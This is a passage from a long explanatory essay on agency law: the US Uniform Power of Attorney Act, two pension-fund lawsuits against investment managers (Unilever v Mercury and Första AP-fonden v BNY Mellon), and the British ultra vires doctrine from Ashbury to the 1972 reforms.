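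The agent has other duties unless the principal changes them. He must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his impartiality, use ordinary care and keep records. He must also cooperate with whoever makes the principal's medical decisions, and try to preserve her estate plan if he knows it and it still serves her interests.

The loyalty rule is milder than the traditional one, which required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Under section 114(d), an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. The drafters chose this rule because most agents are family members with built-in conflicts. A son who expects to inherit from his mother, for example, gains from every dollar he doesn't spend on her care. A rule against all such conflicts would disqualify the people most principals want. Section 115 also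 lets the principal excuse an agent's breaches in advance, except those involving dishonesty, improper motives or reckless indifference.

Enforcement is harder when the principal can't ask questions. The son need not show his records unless a court orders it or one of a few specified parties asks, including a guardian and a government agency that protects vulnerable adults. His sister isn't one of them, but if she is suspicious, Section 116 lets her petition a court to review his conduct. Their mother's other descendants, their mother's caregiver and anyone else who shows sufficient interest in her welfare can do the same. California law is stricter with the agent. According to Financial Advisor's *A New Uniform Act Guides Clients Dealing With Aging Parents*, it presumes a breach of trust if he fails to keep records, and he must rebut the presumption.

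### What a bank may assume

When the son asks the bank to send $50,000 to the niece, the clerk may not know that it is a gift. Section 119 protects anyone who in good faith accepts an acknowledged power of attorney (one that a notary appears to have verified) without *actual knowledge* that it is invalid or that the agent is exceeding his authority. The bank may then treat the son's instruction as properly authorised.

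This protection is broader than apparent authority, which requires a reasonable belief. The Act defines good faith as "honesty in fact", so the bank is still protected if an honest clerk misses signs that a careful one would have noticed. Under section 119(f), only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts, so the bank may still rely on the document even if a colleague in another branch knows that the son is stealing. The protection can extend to a forged power of attorney, except in sales of land, where the older rules still apply and a conveyance under a forged power is void.

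The bank also needs a good reason to refuse. Section 120 gives it seven business days to accept the document or request the agent's certification of the facts under penalty of perjury, a translation, or a lawyer's opinion. If it makes a request, it has five business days after receiving what it asked for to accept the document. It may not insist on its own form. It may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority for the act, or if it reports suspected abuse to adult protective services or knows that somebody else has done so. If it refuses wrongfully, a court can order it to accept the document and pay legal fees. States can choose a narrower version that applies only to the official form and certain military powers of attorney.

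### Who bears the risk of a dishonest agent

The Act can be criticised for favouring banks over vulnerable principals in these provisions. If the son empties his mother's account, the bank can usually rely on section 119, and she is left with a claim against her son, who may have spent the money. Rasmusen argued that principals should pay in disputes like Watteau's because they can choose and watch their agents. A principal with dementia chose her agent but can no longer watch him, and the bank may be the first to see unusual withdrawals.

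The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws describes an exchange in which banks must accept the power of attorney but need not investigate the agent. The principal's protection comes from the express-grant list, the agent's duties and liability, and the wide class of people who can go to court. This answers the criticism only in part. The list may stop an agent from changing a beneficiary, but it does not prevent ordinary withdrawals, which section 208 allows and which a dishonest agent can make as easily as an honest one. The other safeguards work only if someone notices the abuse in time.

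A stronger reply is that refusals hurt the same people. Roth (2014), the prosecuting attorney for Hawaii County, supported a state bill on powers of attorney. He warned that if an agent cannot reach an older person's money, her balance can climb past the $2,000 limit for Medicaid, the public programme that pays for her care, and she can lose her benefits. Her family could then owe a nursing home $30,000 within a month. AARP, the largest American organisation for older people, also endorsed the Act, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Fact Sheet on the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023). That endorsement makes it harder to dismiss the Act as a law for bankers.

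There is too little evidence on abuse to settle the argument. The official comments mention growing national concern about financial abuse, and over 70 percent of the survey's respondents wanted safeguards against it, but neither source shows how often agents steal or whether the Act has changed that. Abuse is also hard to count because no court routinely supervises the agent and the victim may not understand what has happened.

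Twenty-six states had enacted the Act by 2019. Oklahoma followed in 2021, and the National Notary Association reports that the District of Columbia has also adopted it. California was still using the older uniform form in early 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2199* (2026). Illinois kept its own statute but added new grounds for refusal from January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Amends Power Of Attorney Law To Better Protect Third Parties From Invalid Documents*. An Illinois bank may now refuse an agent if it has a reasonable basis to believe that someone has reported him for abusing the principal, even if it does not actually know of a report.

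## Investment mandates: two pension funds that sued their managers

Under the American uniform act, a son who holds his mother's power of attorney may hire an investment manager to decide what to buy and sell for her. Pension funds do the same on a far larger scale. They give a firm a *discretionary mandate*, which is authority to buy and sell investments for a client without asking before each trade, and set *investment guidelines*, the written limits within which the manager uses that authority. Specialists on both sides negotiate these guidelines, which are mostly numerical and longer than the brewers' list of two things Humble could buy.

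Pension funds have sued their managers even when the mandates were carefully drafted. The Unilever pension fund sued its manager in London over heavy losses against a benchmark, and the parties settled before the judge ruled. In a later case, a Swedish state pension fund sued a bank over notes that the guidelines had allowed the bank to buy. The judge in that case ruled on the bank's authority, care and candour as separate questions.

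### How a discretionary mandate is built

The manager is a legal agent in the full sense. According to Cripps (2022), in *The diminishing role of fiduciary law in discretionary portfolio management*, the client keeps ownership of the investments, a custodian looks after them, and the manager makes contracts on the client's behalf within the limits of the mandate. (In some firms people do little more than maintain and supervise the computers that choose the trades, and a later dispute concerned a mandate run with software called K1.)

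A pension fund might give a manager £100 million to invest in British shares. The mandate starts with an objective, such as beating the FTSE All-Share index by one percentage point a year, measured over three years. The index is the *benchmark*, the standard for judging the manager's results. It can be a public index or one the parties put together for this client.

The mandate then lists the permitted assets. The fund might allow shares listed in London and a little cash, but forbid borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). It might also forbid the manager to underwrite share issues, since an underwriter must buy any shares that other investors don't.

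Concentration limits stop the manager from staking too much on one idea. He might have to keep each company below 5 percent of the portfolio, and each industry within a set margin of its share of the index. Many mandates also limit statistical measures of risk, commonly *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that the portfolio has only a small chance of exceeding. If the 5 percent value at risk over a year is £20 million, the portfolio has a one-in-twenty chance of losing at least that much. Cripps, who sits on the boards of two investment funds, describes a retail fund whose daily risk report contains value at risk and 15 other statistics.

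The manager then reports holdings and returns, which inform the next decisions. Some breaches will occur only because prices move. Suppose he puts £4.8 million into one company, just under the 5 percent limit, and its price doubles while other prices stay the same. The holding is now worth £9.6 million in a portfolio of £104.8 million, or about 9 percent. Cripps notes that investment agreements typically distinguish "inadvertent" breaches like this one from those the manager causes by trading. A sensible agreement gives the manager time to correct an inadvertent breach, because an immediate forced sale could cost the client more than the breach.

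A mandate like this combines every kind of wording the bakery owner could have used. The permitted assets are a list, the concentration limits are amounts, and the objective is a purpose. The agreement normally includes a standard of care too. Most of the argument in both lawsuits was about how these parts fit together.

### Unilever's pension fund and Mercury

Mercury Asset Management, a London firm, had managed money for the Unilever Superannuation Fund since 1987. A 2002 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith, published on Mondaq, sets out the main terms of a new agreement the two sides negotiated, which took effect at the start of 1997. Mercury's objective was to beat the benchmark by 1 percent over periods of at least three years. The agreement also had an unusual downside tolerance, under which the fund was not expected to trail the benchmark by more than 3 percent over any four consecutive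 calendar quarters "in normal circumstances". Mercury undertook to exercise "the highest standards of care and expertise".

The fund fell far below that floor, trailing its benchmark by a reported 10.5 percent between January 1997 and March 1998, when the trustee dismissed Mercury. Merrill Lynch had bought Mercury in the meantime, so it inherited the dispute. The trustee sued for £130 million, and the trial opened in the High Court in autumn 2001.

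The trustee argued that a competent manager who had agreed to that tolerance would have controlled the risk of breaching it, and that Mercury had not. It did not claim that Mercury had guaranteed the floor. The British shares were heavily concentrated in general industrial companies, which then performed worst, and light in every other sector, above all financial companies, which performed best. More than three-quarters of the money was in 20 companies. Mercury's British shares ranked last in a comparison with similar portfolios run by specialist managers. The trustee also complained that Mercury had failed to supervise Alistair Lennard, who managed about £600 million of British shares within the £1 billion mandate.

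Lennard's answer was that the contract allowed what he did. He told the court, as Griffiths (2001), in *Lennard says Unilever contract endorsed him*, reported, that he could have held as few as 12 companies, with up to 5 percent of the portfolio in any one of them. He never held fewer than 37. He added that Unilever's own chief investment officer, Wendy Mayall, had sent Mercury a draft in October 1996 that would have raised the limit on a single company to 8 percent. (Twelve companies at 5 percent each make up only 60 percent of a portfolio, so the reported limit can't have been a plain cap. It would make more sense if the 5 percent was measured on top of each company's weight in the index.)

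He also said that his boss, Carol Galley, had wanted him to take more risk because returns were flagging under her. *Fund Manager Testifies in Unilever Case* (Klein, 2001) reported his claim that the risk he took was consistent with a contract that aimed for 1 percent above the benchmark and no more than 3 percent below it. Professional Pensions reported that Mercury's lawyers accused the pension fund of contributory negligence and singled out Mayall. Merrill also counterclaimed £580,000 in unpaid fees and interest.

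If Lennard kept within the concentration limits, he had authority to buy what he bought, but that doesn't fully answer the trustee's complaint, which was about his judgment. Mayall's draft is better evidence for the defence, because a client who proposes looser limits has little reason to be surprised by a concentrated portfolio, but it doesn't show that she accepted this particular bet on industrial companies.

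Mercury's controls were its weakest point. Lennard accepted that the firm had no quantitative procedure for checking whether managers' positions fitted their clients' targets. Managers brainstormed about how portfolios might behave in different economic conditions, and he conceded under questioning that this was something of a "look-and-sniff approach". A firm that agrees to a numerical tolerance but doesn't measure the risk of exceeding it would struggle to show that it took the tolerance into account.

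The parties settled in December 2001, after eight weeks in court, so there was no judgment. Merrill admitted no liability and the sum was confidential, but press reports put it at about £70 million, a little over half the claim. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms*, before the trial the fund was holding out for about £75 million and Merrill had offered £20 million. If these figures are right, Merrill conceded most of the difference. Its lawyers could have thought the evidence had gone badly, or it could have wanted to end the publicity. Herbert Smith warned against reading much into the settlement for that reason.

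Few other pension funds followed Unilever in suing their managers. The law firm CMS later counted only one similar claim reported to have recovered anything, brought by the Sainsbury's pension fund, and it also settled. The more lasting response was a change in how people wrote mandates. A government-commissioned review by Paul Myners had recommended that trustees and managers agree in writing on an objective, a benchmark, risk limits and a timetable for judging results, and the government adopted this as best practice.

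### What a floor 3 points below the benchmark could mean

Because the case settled, no court decided whether the downside tolerance was a promise about results, a target, or a limit on the risk that Mercury could take. A simple calculation helps to choose between these readings.

Let *D* be the portfolio's return over a year minus the benchmark's return, in percentage points. *Tracking error*, or active risk, is the standard deviation of *D*, which measures how widely *D* varies around its average. It is close to zero for a portfolio that copies the benchmark and high for one that holds 20 companies in unusual proportions.

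Now assume that *D* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the manager hits the target on average, so the mean of *D* is 1. The floor is at −3, which is 4 points below that average. If *TE* is the tracking error, the chance of finishing a year below the floor is:

P(*D* < −3) = Φ((−3 − 1) / *TE*) = Φ(−4 / *TE*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. The last column of the table treats three separate years as independent.

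| Tracking error | Distance from average to floor | Chance of breach in one year | Chance of at least one breach in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 standard deviations | about 2% | about 7% |
| 4 points | 1 standard deviation | about 16% | about 40% |
| 8 points | half a standard deviation | about 31% | about 67% |

The Unilever wording was stricter than the last column suggests, because it covered any four successive quarters. Three years contain nine such periods, and a fund can breach the floor in a period that spans two calendar years.

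The floor makes little sense as a promise. Even the cautious manager in the first row would break it about once in 44 years without doing anything wrong. He could make a breach almost impossible by copying the index, but then he would have no prospect of beating it by a point. Herbert Smith likewise pointed out that a manager has to depart from the benchmark to beat it, and that any departure might turn out badly. A manager who promised the floor would in effect be selling the client insurance, and the trustee never claimed that Mercury had done so.

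If the floor were only a target, it would add almost nothing, because a manager who aims to beat the benchmark by 1 point is already aiming not to fall 3 points below it.

The floor limits how much risk the manager can take. If "not expected" in normal circumstances means no more than one year in twenty, the tracking error must stay below about 2.4 points. If it means one year in ten, the ceiling is about 3.1. As Herbert Smith described it, the agreement gave the size of the shortfall but not the probability, so two people reading it in good faith could calculate quite different ceilings. When Mercury later introduced formal controls, it limited its managers to 4 percent active risk. At that limit, a fund with this floor and target would still fall below the floor about one year in six.

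If the floor is read as a risk limit, a manager breaches it as soon as he takes too much risk, whatever the year's return. A manager running a tracking error of 8 points will finish above the floor in about seven years out of ten, but he is in breach in all ten. A careful manager can finish below the floor in a bad year without having breached the limit. The result is still useful evidence, because a return below the floor is about seven times as likely at a tracking error of 4 points as at 2, and more than 13 times as likely at 8. But a client who wants to enforce the limit has to check the holdings before a loss occurs.

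According to Klein, the fund's lawyers said that active risk rose from around 2 percent under Galley to more than 5 percent under Lennard. In this model, that raises the yearly chance of a breach from about 2 percent to at least 21 percent, so a breach would be hard to describe as unexpected in normal circumstances.

Lennard could reply, though, that he ran only three-fifths of the mandate. If the 5 percent tracking error was for his shares alone and the rest had tracked its benchmark exactly, the tracking error of the whole would have been 3 points and the chance of a breach about 9 percent. Whether that was too high depends on what chance of a breach was acceptable, which nobody wrote down.

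The bell curve is itself a generous assumption. Under it, a manager with a tracking error of 5 points and an average gain of 1 point a year has only about a 2 percent chance of falling 10.5 points short over fifteen months. Lennard's bets may have been unlucky, but the true risk may also have been higher than the tracking error indicated, or his expected gain lower than 1 point. Just Food, a trade news site, reported that Mercury's own head of risk management, Peter Stanyer, admitted in court that he had told colleagues the tool he used to measure managers' risk was "to a degree, built on sand".

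### The Swedish fund's guidelines

Första AP-fonden is one of five funds that cover temporary shortfalls in the Swedish state pension system. In 2004 it hired the bank that became Bank of New York Mellon to look after its securities and lend them out. In securities lending, a borrower such as a broker borrows shares and hands over cash as collateral. The owner of the shares pays the borrower interest on that cash, so it profits only if it can invest the cash at a higher rate. The fund gave the bank discretion over how to invest the cash. The fund kept 85 percent of the net revenue and bore the investment losses, unless they resulted from the bank's negligence, wilful default or fraud, or from a breach of the agreement.

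The dispute reached the Commercial Court in London in 2013. Mr Justice Blair set out the guidelines in *Första AP-fonden v Bank of New York Mellon SA/NV*. They began with objectives, including to "safeguard principal", which means not losing the money invested. They then listed acceptable instruments with minimum credit ratings and limited how long each could run. The last part, on diversification, allowed no more than 40 percent of the account to be in securities with floating interest rates and none in illiquid securities, defined as ones that could not be sold without materially depressing the price for lack of other trading. A separate clause required the bank to act with the care, skill, prudence and diligence of a prudent person in the same business.

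In spring 2007 the bank bought notes for the fund from Sigma, a Cayman Islands finance company. US$5.5 million of the notes were due in March 2009 and US$30 million in October 2008. They had the top credit rating, AAA. Sigma issued fairly short-term notes and used the money to buy longer-term debt that paid more interest. This worked as long as investors kept buying new notes as the old ones fell due, but they stopped during the credit crisis that began in mid-2007. Sigma issued its last notes in October 2007 and defaulted in September 2008. The fund sued over the purchase, the bank's decision to keep the notes, and what the bank told it in May 2008.

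### Buying the notes

The fund argued that the objective to "safeguard principal" limited the bank's authority, so the bank could buy only investments nearly certain to repay in full. The guidelines gave this argument some support, because they described the detailed standards as designed to "complement" the objectives, which suggests that the objectives came first.

Blair disagreed. He used "mandate" narrowly, to mean the bank's authority to invest, and found that only the list and the numerical limits defined that authority. He accepted that preserving the principal was the fund's chief aim, but thought the phrase was too vague to define the bank's powers, because both sides needed to know where those powers ended.

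His reason is stronger because the bank would have to make good the loss on an unauthorised purchase however careful it had been. It would be harsh to impose that liability on the basis of a phrase whose meaning becomes clear only after the investment has failed.

The 40 percent limit shows that authority can depend on simple arithmetic. The bank's own records gave both 26 April and 30 April 2007 as the date it bought US$30 million of Sigma notes. On 26 April floating-rate securities made up 38.33 percent of the fund's account, which was worth US$2.066 billion, and adding the notes raised the figure to 39.78 percent. By 30 April the account had shrunk slightly, because its size depended on how many securities were on loan, and the figure was 41.4 percent.

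Both sides agreed that if the later date was right, the purchase was unauthorised and the bank had to pay. Blair chose the date four days earlier, 26 April, when the bank had placed a single US$300 million order for many clients. He reasoned that the bank had to know how much each client could take when it placed the order. The fund's claim to have the whole US$30 million purchase treated as unauthorised therefore failed.

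Blair also rejected the fund's argument that the notes were illiquid from the start, holding that they were liquid, within the meaning of the guidelines, when the bank bought them. Few holders traded the notes, since most kept them until they fell due. But Sigma was selling about US$50 billion of new notes a year, and when the bank had sold existing ones, it had received almost exactly their face value.

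This settled only the question of authority. The fund's barrister, Ali Malek, asked whether the bank could have bought Sigma notes in early 2008, when they were still rated AAA. The bank replied that the guidelines did not allow them because they had become illiquid by then. Blair called that a partial answer. Even if the notes had still been technically liquid, no prudent agent would have bought them for the fund at that point. The purchase could have been within the bank's authority and still have breached its duty of care.

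Blair held that the fund could not use the duty of care to complain that AAA asset-backed securities were unsuitable as a class, because it had expressly allowed them. It had to show that the bank was careless in choosing these particular notes, and it could not do so on the evidence from 2007. The bank's analysts had done their own research on Sigma and had not relied on the rating alone. Bank of New York, before its merger with Mellon, had separately approved Sigma for its own clients. Money market funds, which are cautious investors, held most of the debt of companies like Sigma. The notes looked bad after the crisis, but Blair refused to judge the purchase by what people learned later.

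### Keeping them

The bank argued that the guidelines applied only on the day of a purchase, but Blair rejected this as a general rule. The bank had a continuing duty to check the account against the guidelines and to keep the objectives in mind, although the objectives did not limit its authority. How it had to respond to a breach depended on the guideline.

The minimum ratings applied only at purchase, because the guidelines expressly provided for that. The ban on illiquid securities also applied only at purchase, but for a practical reason. If it continued to apply afterward, the bank might have to sell just as buyers disappeared, which would work against the goal of safeguarding principal.

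The 40 percent limit did continue. In February 2008 the bank discovered that floating-rate securities had reached 55 percent of the account. Its staff wrote that this was "an operational error on our part" and that the account had been in breach for months. With the fund's approval, the bank brought the account back within the limit by 20 March without taking losses.

The remaining question was whether care required the bank to get rid of the Sigma notes. Blair had little hesitation in finding that it did not in 2007, because the bank reasonably expected repayment and many people in the market thought conditions would return to normal in early 2008. The fund's argument grew stronger over time. In January 2008, a colleague at the bank's asset management arm asked Sigma's managers whether a note due in March 2009 would be repaid, and they replied, "Your guess is as good as mine." Blair found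 that by April the prevailing view in the bank was no longer that Sigma would pay in full.

He still found that the bank had no duty to sell. A sale would have meant a large loss. The alternative was a "ratio trade", in which Sigma took back its notes at face value if the holder bought about three times as much of Sigma's other assets. That avoided an immediate loss but greatly increased the holder's exposure to the market. Ratio trades were also outside the fund's guidelines, so the bank would have broken the agreement by making one without permission.

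The guidelines thus left the most important decision to the fund. This protected the fund from a drastic trade it had never approved, but the fund could decide sensibly only if the bank told it how bad things were.

Blair thought it arguable whether the bank should have called sooner, and found for the bank "on balance". He refused to recognise a general duty to keep the client fully informed. The fund's own witnesses said they had expected the bank to get on with managing the portfolio, and the bank warned that such a duty would overwhelm clients with information. But Blair accepted that an agent's duty of care may require it to tell the client about a serious risk of loss.

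### Two telephone calls in May 2008

On 1 May 2008 the company that supplied the bank's prices cut its figures for the fund's notes to 70 and 68 percent of face value. The fund now had a paper loss of about US$10.5 million. A spreadsheet that circulated inside the bank that day put the chance of default on notes like these at 75 percent and the loss in a default at 38 percent, which gives an expected loss of 28.5 percent.

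In telephone calls on 16 and 19 May, the bank told the fund that there was no need to panic and that it remained confident the notes would pay out in full. In a letter dated 19 May to another client, which held Sigma notes with the same two maturity dates, the bank warned of a "significant likelihood" that Sigma would default and recommended a ratio trade. The bank argued in court that these were two ways of putting the same message, but Blair found them irreconcilable.

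He also had evidence of how the bank acted when its own money was at risk. In late April it had discovered that it bought US$50 million of Sigma notes for a different client in breach of that client's guidelines, so the bank would bear any loss. The co-head of securities lending wrote that Sigma was "likely to default" by mid-September. The bank got rid of those notes through a ratio trade.

The fund won on this third claim. Blair held that once the bank contacted its client about a risky holding, it had to give a fair view of the danger of default and loss, and of the alternatives to keeping the notes. The bank had "seriously played down the risks", though not deliberately. An email on 23 May mentioned a possible asset swap, but it lacked the detail other clients received and did not correct the reassurance. The bank also could not rely on the guidelines having ruled out a ratio trade, because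 it was inviting other clients to relax their guidelines and this client could have relaxed its own.

The bank incurred liability by calling the fund in May but not by failing to call in April. Saying nothing in May would not have been safe either, because Blair held that the sharp fall in the reported price had created a duty to contact the fund. The objection that the ruling rewards silence has more force for the weeks before, when senior staff already expected trouble and the fund was still receiving reports that showed the notes near face value.

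The fund also accused the bank of breaching fiduciary duties of loyalty. Blair accepted that a securities lending agent can owe such duties, but he considered these complaints to be about competence, calling them "negligence claims dressed up in fiduciary garb". English law treats a loyal agent's poor work as carelessness rather than disloyalty. The bank's duties to take care and to describe the risk fairly came from the contract and the law of negligence, and they applied even though the guidelines plainly allowed the investment.

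The bank said the fund was partly to blame for its loss. The fund received a daily list of its holdings, which included Sigma, and its head of risk looked at the reports perhaps once a quarter. Blair thought professional investors could have done more, but he made no deduction because nothing the bank said in May suggested that the fund needed a second opinion.

The fund's witnesses persuaded Blair that, with a fair warning, the fund would have left Sigma and received about US$25 million to US$26 million for its notes. After the default it received only about US$1.8 million. The difference is roughly US$23 million to US$24 million before interest, compared with the US$33.7 million the fund would have claimed if the purchase itself had been unauthorised. Blair left the parties to agree the final amount.

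Both sides welcomed parts of the result. Du Chenne's *Court Favors Swedish AP-fund Over BNY Mellon in Securities Lending Lawsuit* quotes the fund's managing director, who said the fund had acted correctly, and a statement from the bank, which stressed that it had been right to buy the notes and to plan to hold them. By the time of the judgment, the fund was still lending its securities but no longer let anyone reinvest the cash.

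## Corporate purpose in Britain: from void contracts to unrestricted objects

An investment manager who breaks a client's guidelines may have to compensate the client for the loss, but the client can approve the trade afterwards. For about a century, British companies faced a much stricter limit. Every registered company needed an *objects clause*, the part of its constitution that states the business it exists to carry on. Any contract outside that business was void, and the shareholders could not approve it afterwards, even unanimously.

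### The Belgian railway

The rule dates from *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v. Riche* (1875). The company had registered under the Companies Act 1862. Its memorandum of association, the founding document it filed with a public registrar, listed its objects. These allowed it to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway plant, carry on business as mechanical engineers and general contractors, and work mines. Its directors then agreed to finance a railway from Antwerp to Tournai in Belgium, which a contractor named Riche and his brother were to build. The company later backed out and, when Riche sued, pleaded that its own contract was ultra vires.

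Riche's strongest argument rested on the words "general contractors" in the company's objects. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read them together with "mechanical engineers", because on their own they would have let the company contract for anything. Financing a railway was therefore outside the objects.

That still left the question of what should happen to the contract. In the court below, Mr Justice Blackburn had argued that a corporation can make any contract unless Parliament shows an intention to take this power away, and he found no such intention in the 1862 Act. On his view, the objects clause limited the authority of the directors and a majority of shareholders over an unwilling minority, so the shareholders could waive the limit if they all agreed.

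The Lords took the opposite view. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, held that the Act brought a company into existence only for its stated objects. He concluded that the contract was beyond the company's capacity and that even the unanimous assent of its shareholders could not have ratified it.

He based this on section 12 of the Act, which barred a company from altering its memorandum except to reorganise its share capital or, with government consent, to change its name. If shareholders could ratify contracts outside the objects, they could in effect change the objects by ratifying one such contract after another.

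### Whom the rule was meant to protect

Parliament had introduced general limited liability in 1855, so shareholders now risked only the money they had put in or promised, and creditors could claim only against the company's own assets. Estates Gazette's *Companies and ultra vires* gives the usual justification for the ultra vires rule, that it protected both groups by keeping the company's funds for its stated purposes. A carriage works, for example, could not spend its shareholders' or lenders' money on a Belgian railway.

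The bank's protection was weak in practice. Goldenberg (1975), in *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*, examined the rule for law reformers in Alberta, where it was still in full force. He found that a creditor whose loan was within the objects had no good way to stop the company from spending the money on something else. In *Page v. Austen* (1884), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to treat a company's property as a trust fund for its general creditors. Directors owed their duties to the company, so a creditor could not sue them for breaching those duties.

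Shareholders had the more useful right to ask a court to stop an ultra vires act before it happened. Rastogi, in *A Comparative Study of the Ultra-Vires Rule in Corporate Law*, reports the objection that they did not need this protection because they already had the limited liability they had bargained for. The Lords then gave them a second protection, and whoever had dealt with the company bore the loss.

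### Lists that covered everything

Lawyers used to list as many objects as possible when forming a company. Lord Justice Harman joked that a man who opened a grocery usually also took "the power to bridge the mighty Zambesi". Lawyers wrote these long lists because objects were hard to change later. At first a company could not change them at all, until Parliament allowed some changes. Under the Companies Act 1929, a change still needed a court's confirmation and had to fit certain categories.

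The courts had already softened the rule a little. In *Attorney General v. Great Eastern Railway* (1880), the Lords held that a company could do whatever was fairly incidental to its objects, unless its constitution expressly forbade it. Lawyers came to distinguish a company's objects, the ends it exists to pursue, from its powers, the means of pursuing them. A bakery company could buy a van to deliver bread without listing vans in its memorandum, but it could not use this implied power to start a taxi service.

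The judges resisted the long lists by looking for a main object. If a memorandum began with rubber planting and then listed thirty other trades, they treated the planting as the company's real business and the rest as means of carrying it on. Lawyers responded by adding a clause that declared every item a separate object, with none subordinate to another.

In *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918), the Lords had to decide whether that clause worked. Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had a very long list of objects ending with such a clause. It had underwritten shares in an oil company, which was hard to defend if the rubber and tobacco estates were its only true object. The Lords disliked the drafting but gave effect to it, and held that the company had the capacity to underwrite the shares. Lord Parker reasoned that an outsider may assume a company can do whatever its memorandum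 expressly authorises.

That reasoning is fair to outsiders, who have only the document to go on, but it left shareholders with little protection. As Rastogi observes, once managers had a wide enough clause, the rule could no longer keep the company's money in the business investors had in mind. After 1918 the limit was strict only for companies whose founders had drafted the clause narrowly, by choice or on poor advice.

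### Dressmakers and veneered panels

*Re Jon Beauforte* (1953) concerned one of those companies. It had made ladies' dresses, and its objects clause covered little else, but it decided to start making veneered panels. It hired a builder to put up a factory and ordered veneers from one supplier and coke, a fuel, from another. The panel business failed, and the company went into liquidation owing money to all three.

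The court held that none of them could claim, because making panels was outside the company's objects and the contracts were therefore void. The coke supplier had the best argument, since the coke might have been for heating a dress factory, which the objects allowed. But the company had ordered it on notepaper that described the firm as "veneered panel manufacturers", so the supplier knew what the fuel was for. The law also treated him as knowing what the memorandum allowed, although he had never seen the objects clause. Under the doctrine of *constructive notice*, everyone who dealt with a company counted as having read its memorandum, because anyone could inspect it at the public registry. The supplier was therefore taken to know that the order was ultra vires.

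Goldenberg points out that courts often confused a company's lack of capacity with a supplier's notice. If a contract is void because the company lacks capacity, it makes no difference what the supplier knew. The builder and the veneer supplier would have lost on that ground alone. Notice mattered for the coke because, unlike the veneers, it could have been used in either business.

The law offered some other remedies. A supplier could take back goods that he could still identify in the company's hands. Someone whose money had paid the company's valid debts could take over those creditors' claims. Neither remedy fitted these suppliers. A fuel supplier, for example, could not take back fuel that the factory had already burned.

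Because the company was insolvent, every claim the court rejected left more for the remaining creditors. Suppose the liquidator had £5,000 to distribute, and the company owed £10,000 for dressmaking and £10,000 for panels. If everyone could claim, each creditor would get 25p in the pound. With the panel contracts void, the dressmaking creditors would get 50p in the pound and the panel creditors nothing. In that sense the rule protected people who had dealt with the authorised business, but only by reducing what was left for others who had acted just as honestly.

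The company could easily have avoided the problem. Since 1948 it had been able to change its objects by a special resolution, which needs three-quarters of the votes cast, but apparently nobody noticed that it had to. The coke supplier would have had to get and interpret every customer's memorandum to protect himself. On Rasmusen's principle that a loss should fall on whoever could more easily have prevented it, the company should have borne this one, but *Beauforte* left it with the supplier.

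### Why two committees disagreed

In 1945 the Cohen Committee, which reviewed company law for the government, recommended that a company should have all the powers of a natural person in its dealings with outsiders. The objects clause would have survived only as a contract between the company and its shareholders about what the directors could do. The Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, foresaw serious difficulties. Parliament kept the ultra vires doctrine and, in section 5 of the Companies Act 1948, only made the clause easier to alter, by special resolution.

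The Jenkins Committee explained the difficulty in 1962. A company is not a natural person, so it can act only through directors and other agents to whom it has delegated powers. Even if a statute allowed the dress company to do anything a person can do, that would not settle how much of this its directors could do on its behalf. If the company had authorised them only to run a dress business, the coke supplier would still lose. His contract would fail because the directors lacked authority rather than because the company lacked capacity, and constructive notice would stop him from claiming he did not know of the restriction.

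Jenkins therefore preferred to keep the doctrine and change the rule on constructive notice. According to Rastogi, the proposal would have let an outsider enforce his contract unless he actually knew the contents of the company's documents. This would have protected the coke supplier, but it would have given less protection to a bank that asked for a copy of the memorandum, as careful lenders do, and misread it.

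Jenkins was right that the company's capacity and the directors' authority were separate problems. Later reforms all had to address both, in separate provisions, because fixing only one would have left outsiders exposed. But the need for two provisions was a poor reason to keep the ultra vires doctrine. Cohen's plan is close to the law Parliament passed in 2006, though until then Parliament adopted neither committee's solution.

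### Whatever the directors think advantageous

While reform stalled, lawyers found a shorter way round the rule than a list of objects. Bell Houses, a housing estate developer, had introduced City Wall Properties to a source of finance and claimed a fee of £20,000. City Wall refused to pay, arguing that the contract was ultra vires because arranging finance for others was not part of Bell Houses' business.

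Bell Houses' memorandum allowed the company to carry on any other business that its directors thought it could advantageously carry on in connection with its existing business. In *Bell Houses v. City Wall Properties* (1966), the Court of Appeal held that, under this clause, an activity was within the company's objects if the directors honestly thought it would help the business, even if a judge would have disagreed.

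The Bell Houses clause changed the type of limit as well as its width. A judge can compare a contract with a list of trades, even an absurdly long one, but under this clause he had mainly to ask what the directors believed. The directors, whom the objects clause was supposed to restrain, could now extend it by forming an opinion.

City Wall's defence also shows how far the rule had drifted from its purpose. City Wall was a customer trying to avoid a bill, and Bell Houses' shareholders would have been worse off if it had succeeded. Courts tended to dislike such arguments. Goldenberg describes *Breckenridge Speedway v. The Queen* (1967), in which an Alberta court rejected a borrower's argument that it could keep the money because the lender had no power to lend it.

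Even so, wide drafting did not remove every risk for lenders. In *Re Introductions* (1969), the case in which Harman made his remark about the Zambesi, a company that began by providing services to foreign visitors had turned to pig breeding. Its bank lent it money for the pigs, having seen the memorandum and knowing what the loan was for. The memorandum gave a power to borrow and declared every item an independent object. The Court of Appeal held that borrowing cannot be an end in itself, so a loan for an unauthorised business was void. Lenders therefore still had to consider whether an item listed as an object was really only a power.

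### What Europe required in 1972

Parliament acted when the United Kingdom joined the European Economic Community, whose First Directive on company law required members to protect outsiders. Article 9 made a company's acts binding on it even if they fell outside its objects. Member states could make an exception where the outsider knew the act was outside the objects or could not have been unaware of it, but public filing of the company's constitution did not by itself prove this.

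Britain implemented the article in section 9(1) of the European Communities Act 1972, which later became section 35 of the Companies Act 1985. If someone dealt with a company in good faith, the law treated any transaction "decided on by the directors" as within the company's capacity, and the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution. The outsider did not have to check either point, and the company had to prove any bad faith.

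For the first time, therefore, someone who sold the bakery company a taxi van could enforce the sale despite its objects clause. This ended the rule of *Beauforte* for most ordinary suppliers. But the protection had gaps:

- **Knowledge.** A dealer who knew that the purchase was ultra vires was not in good faith and could not rely on the section.
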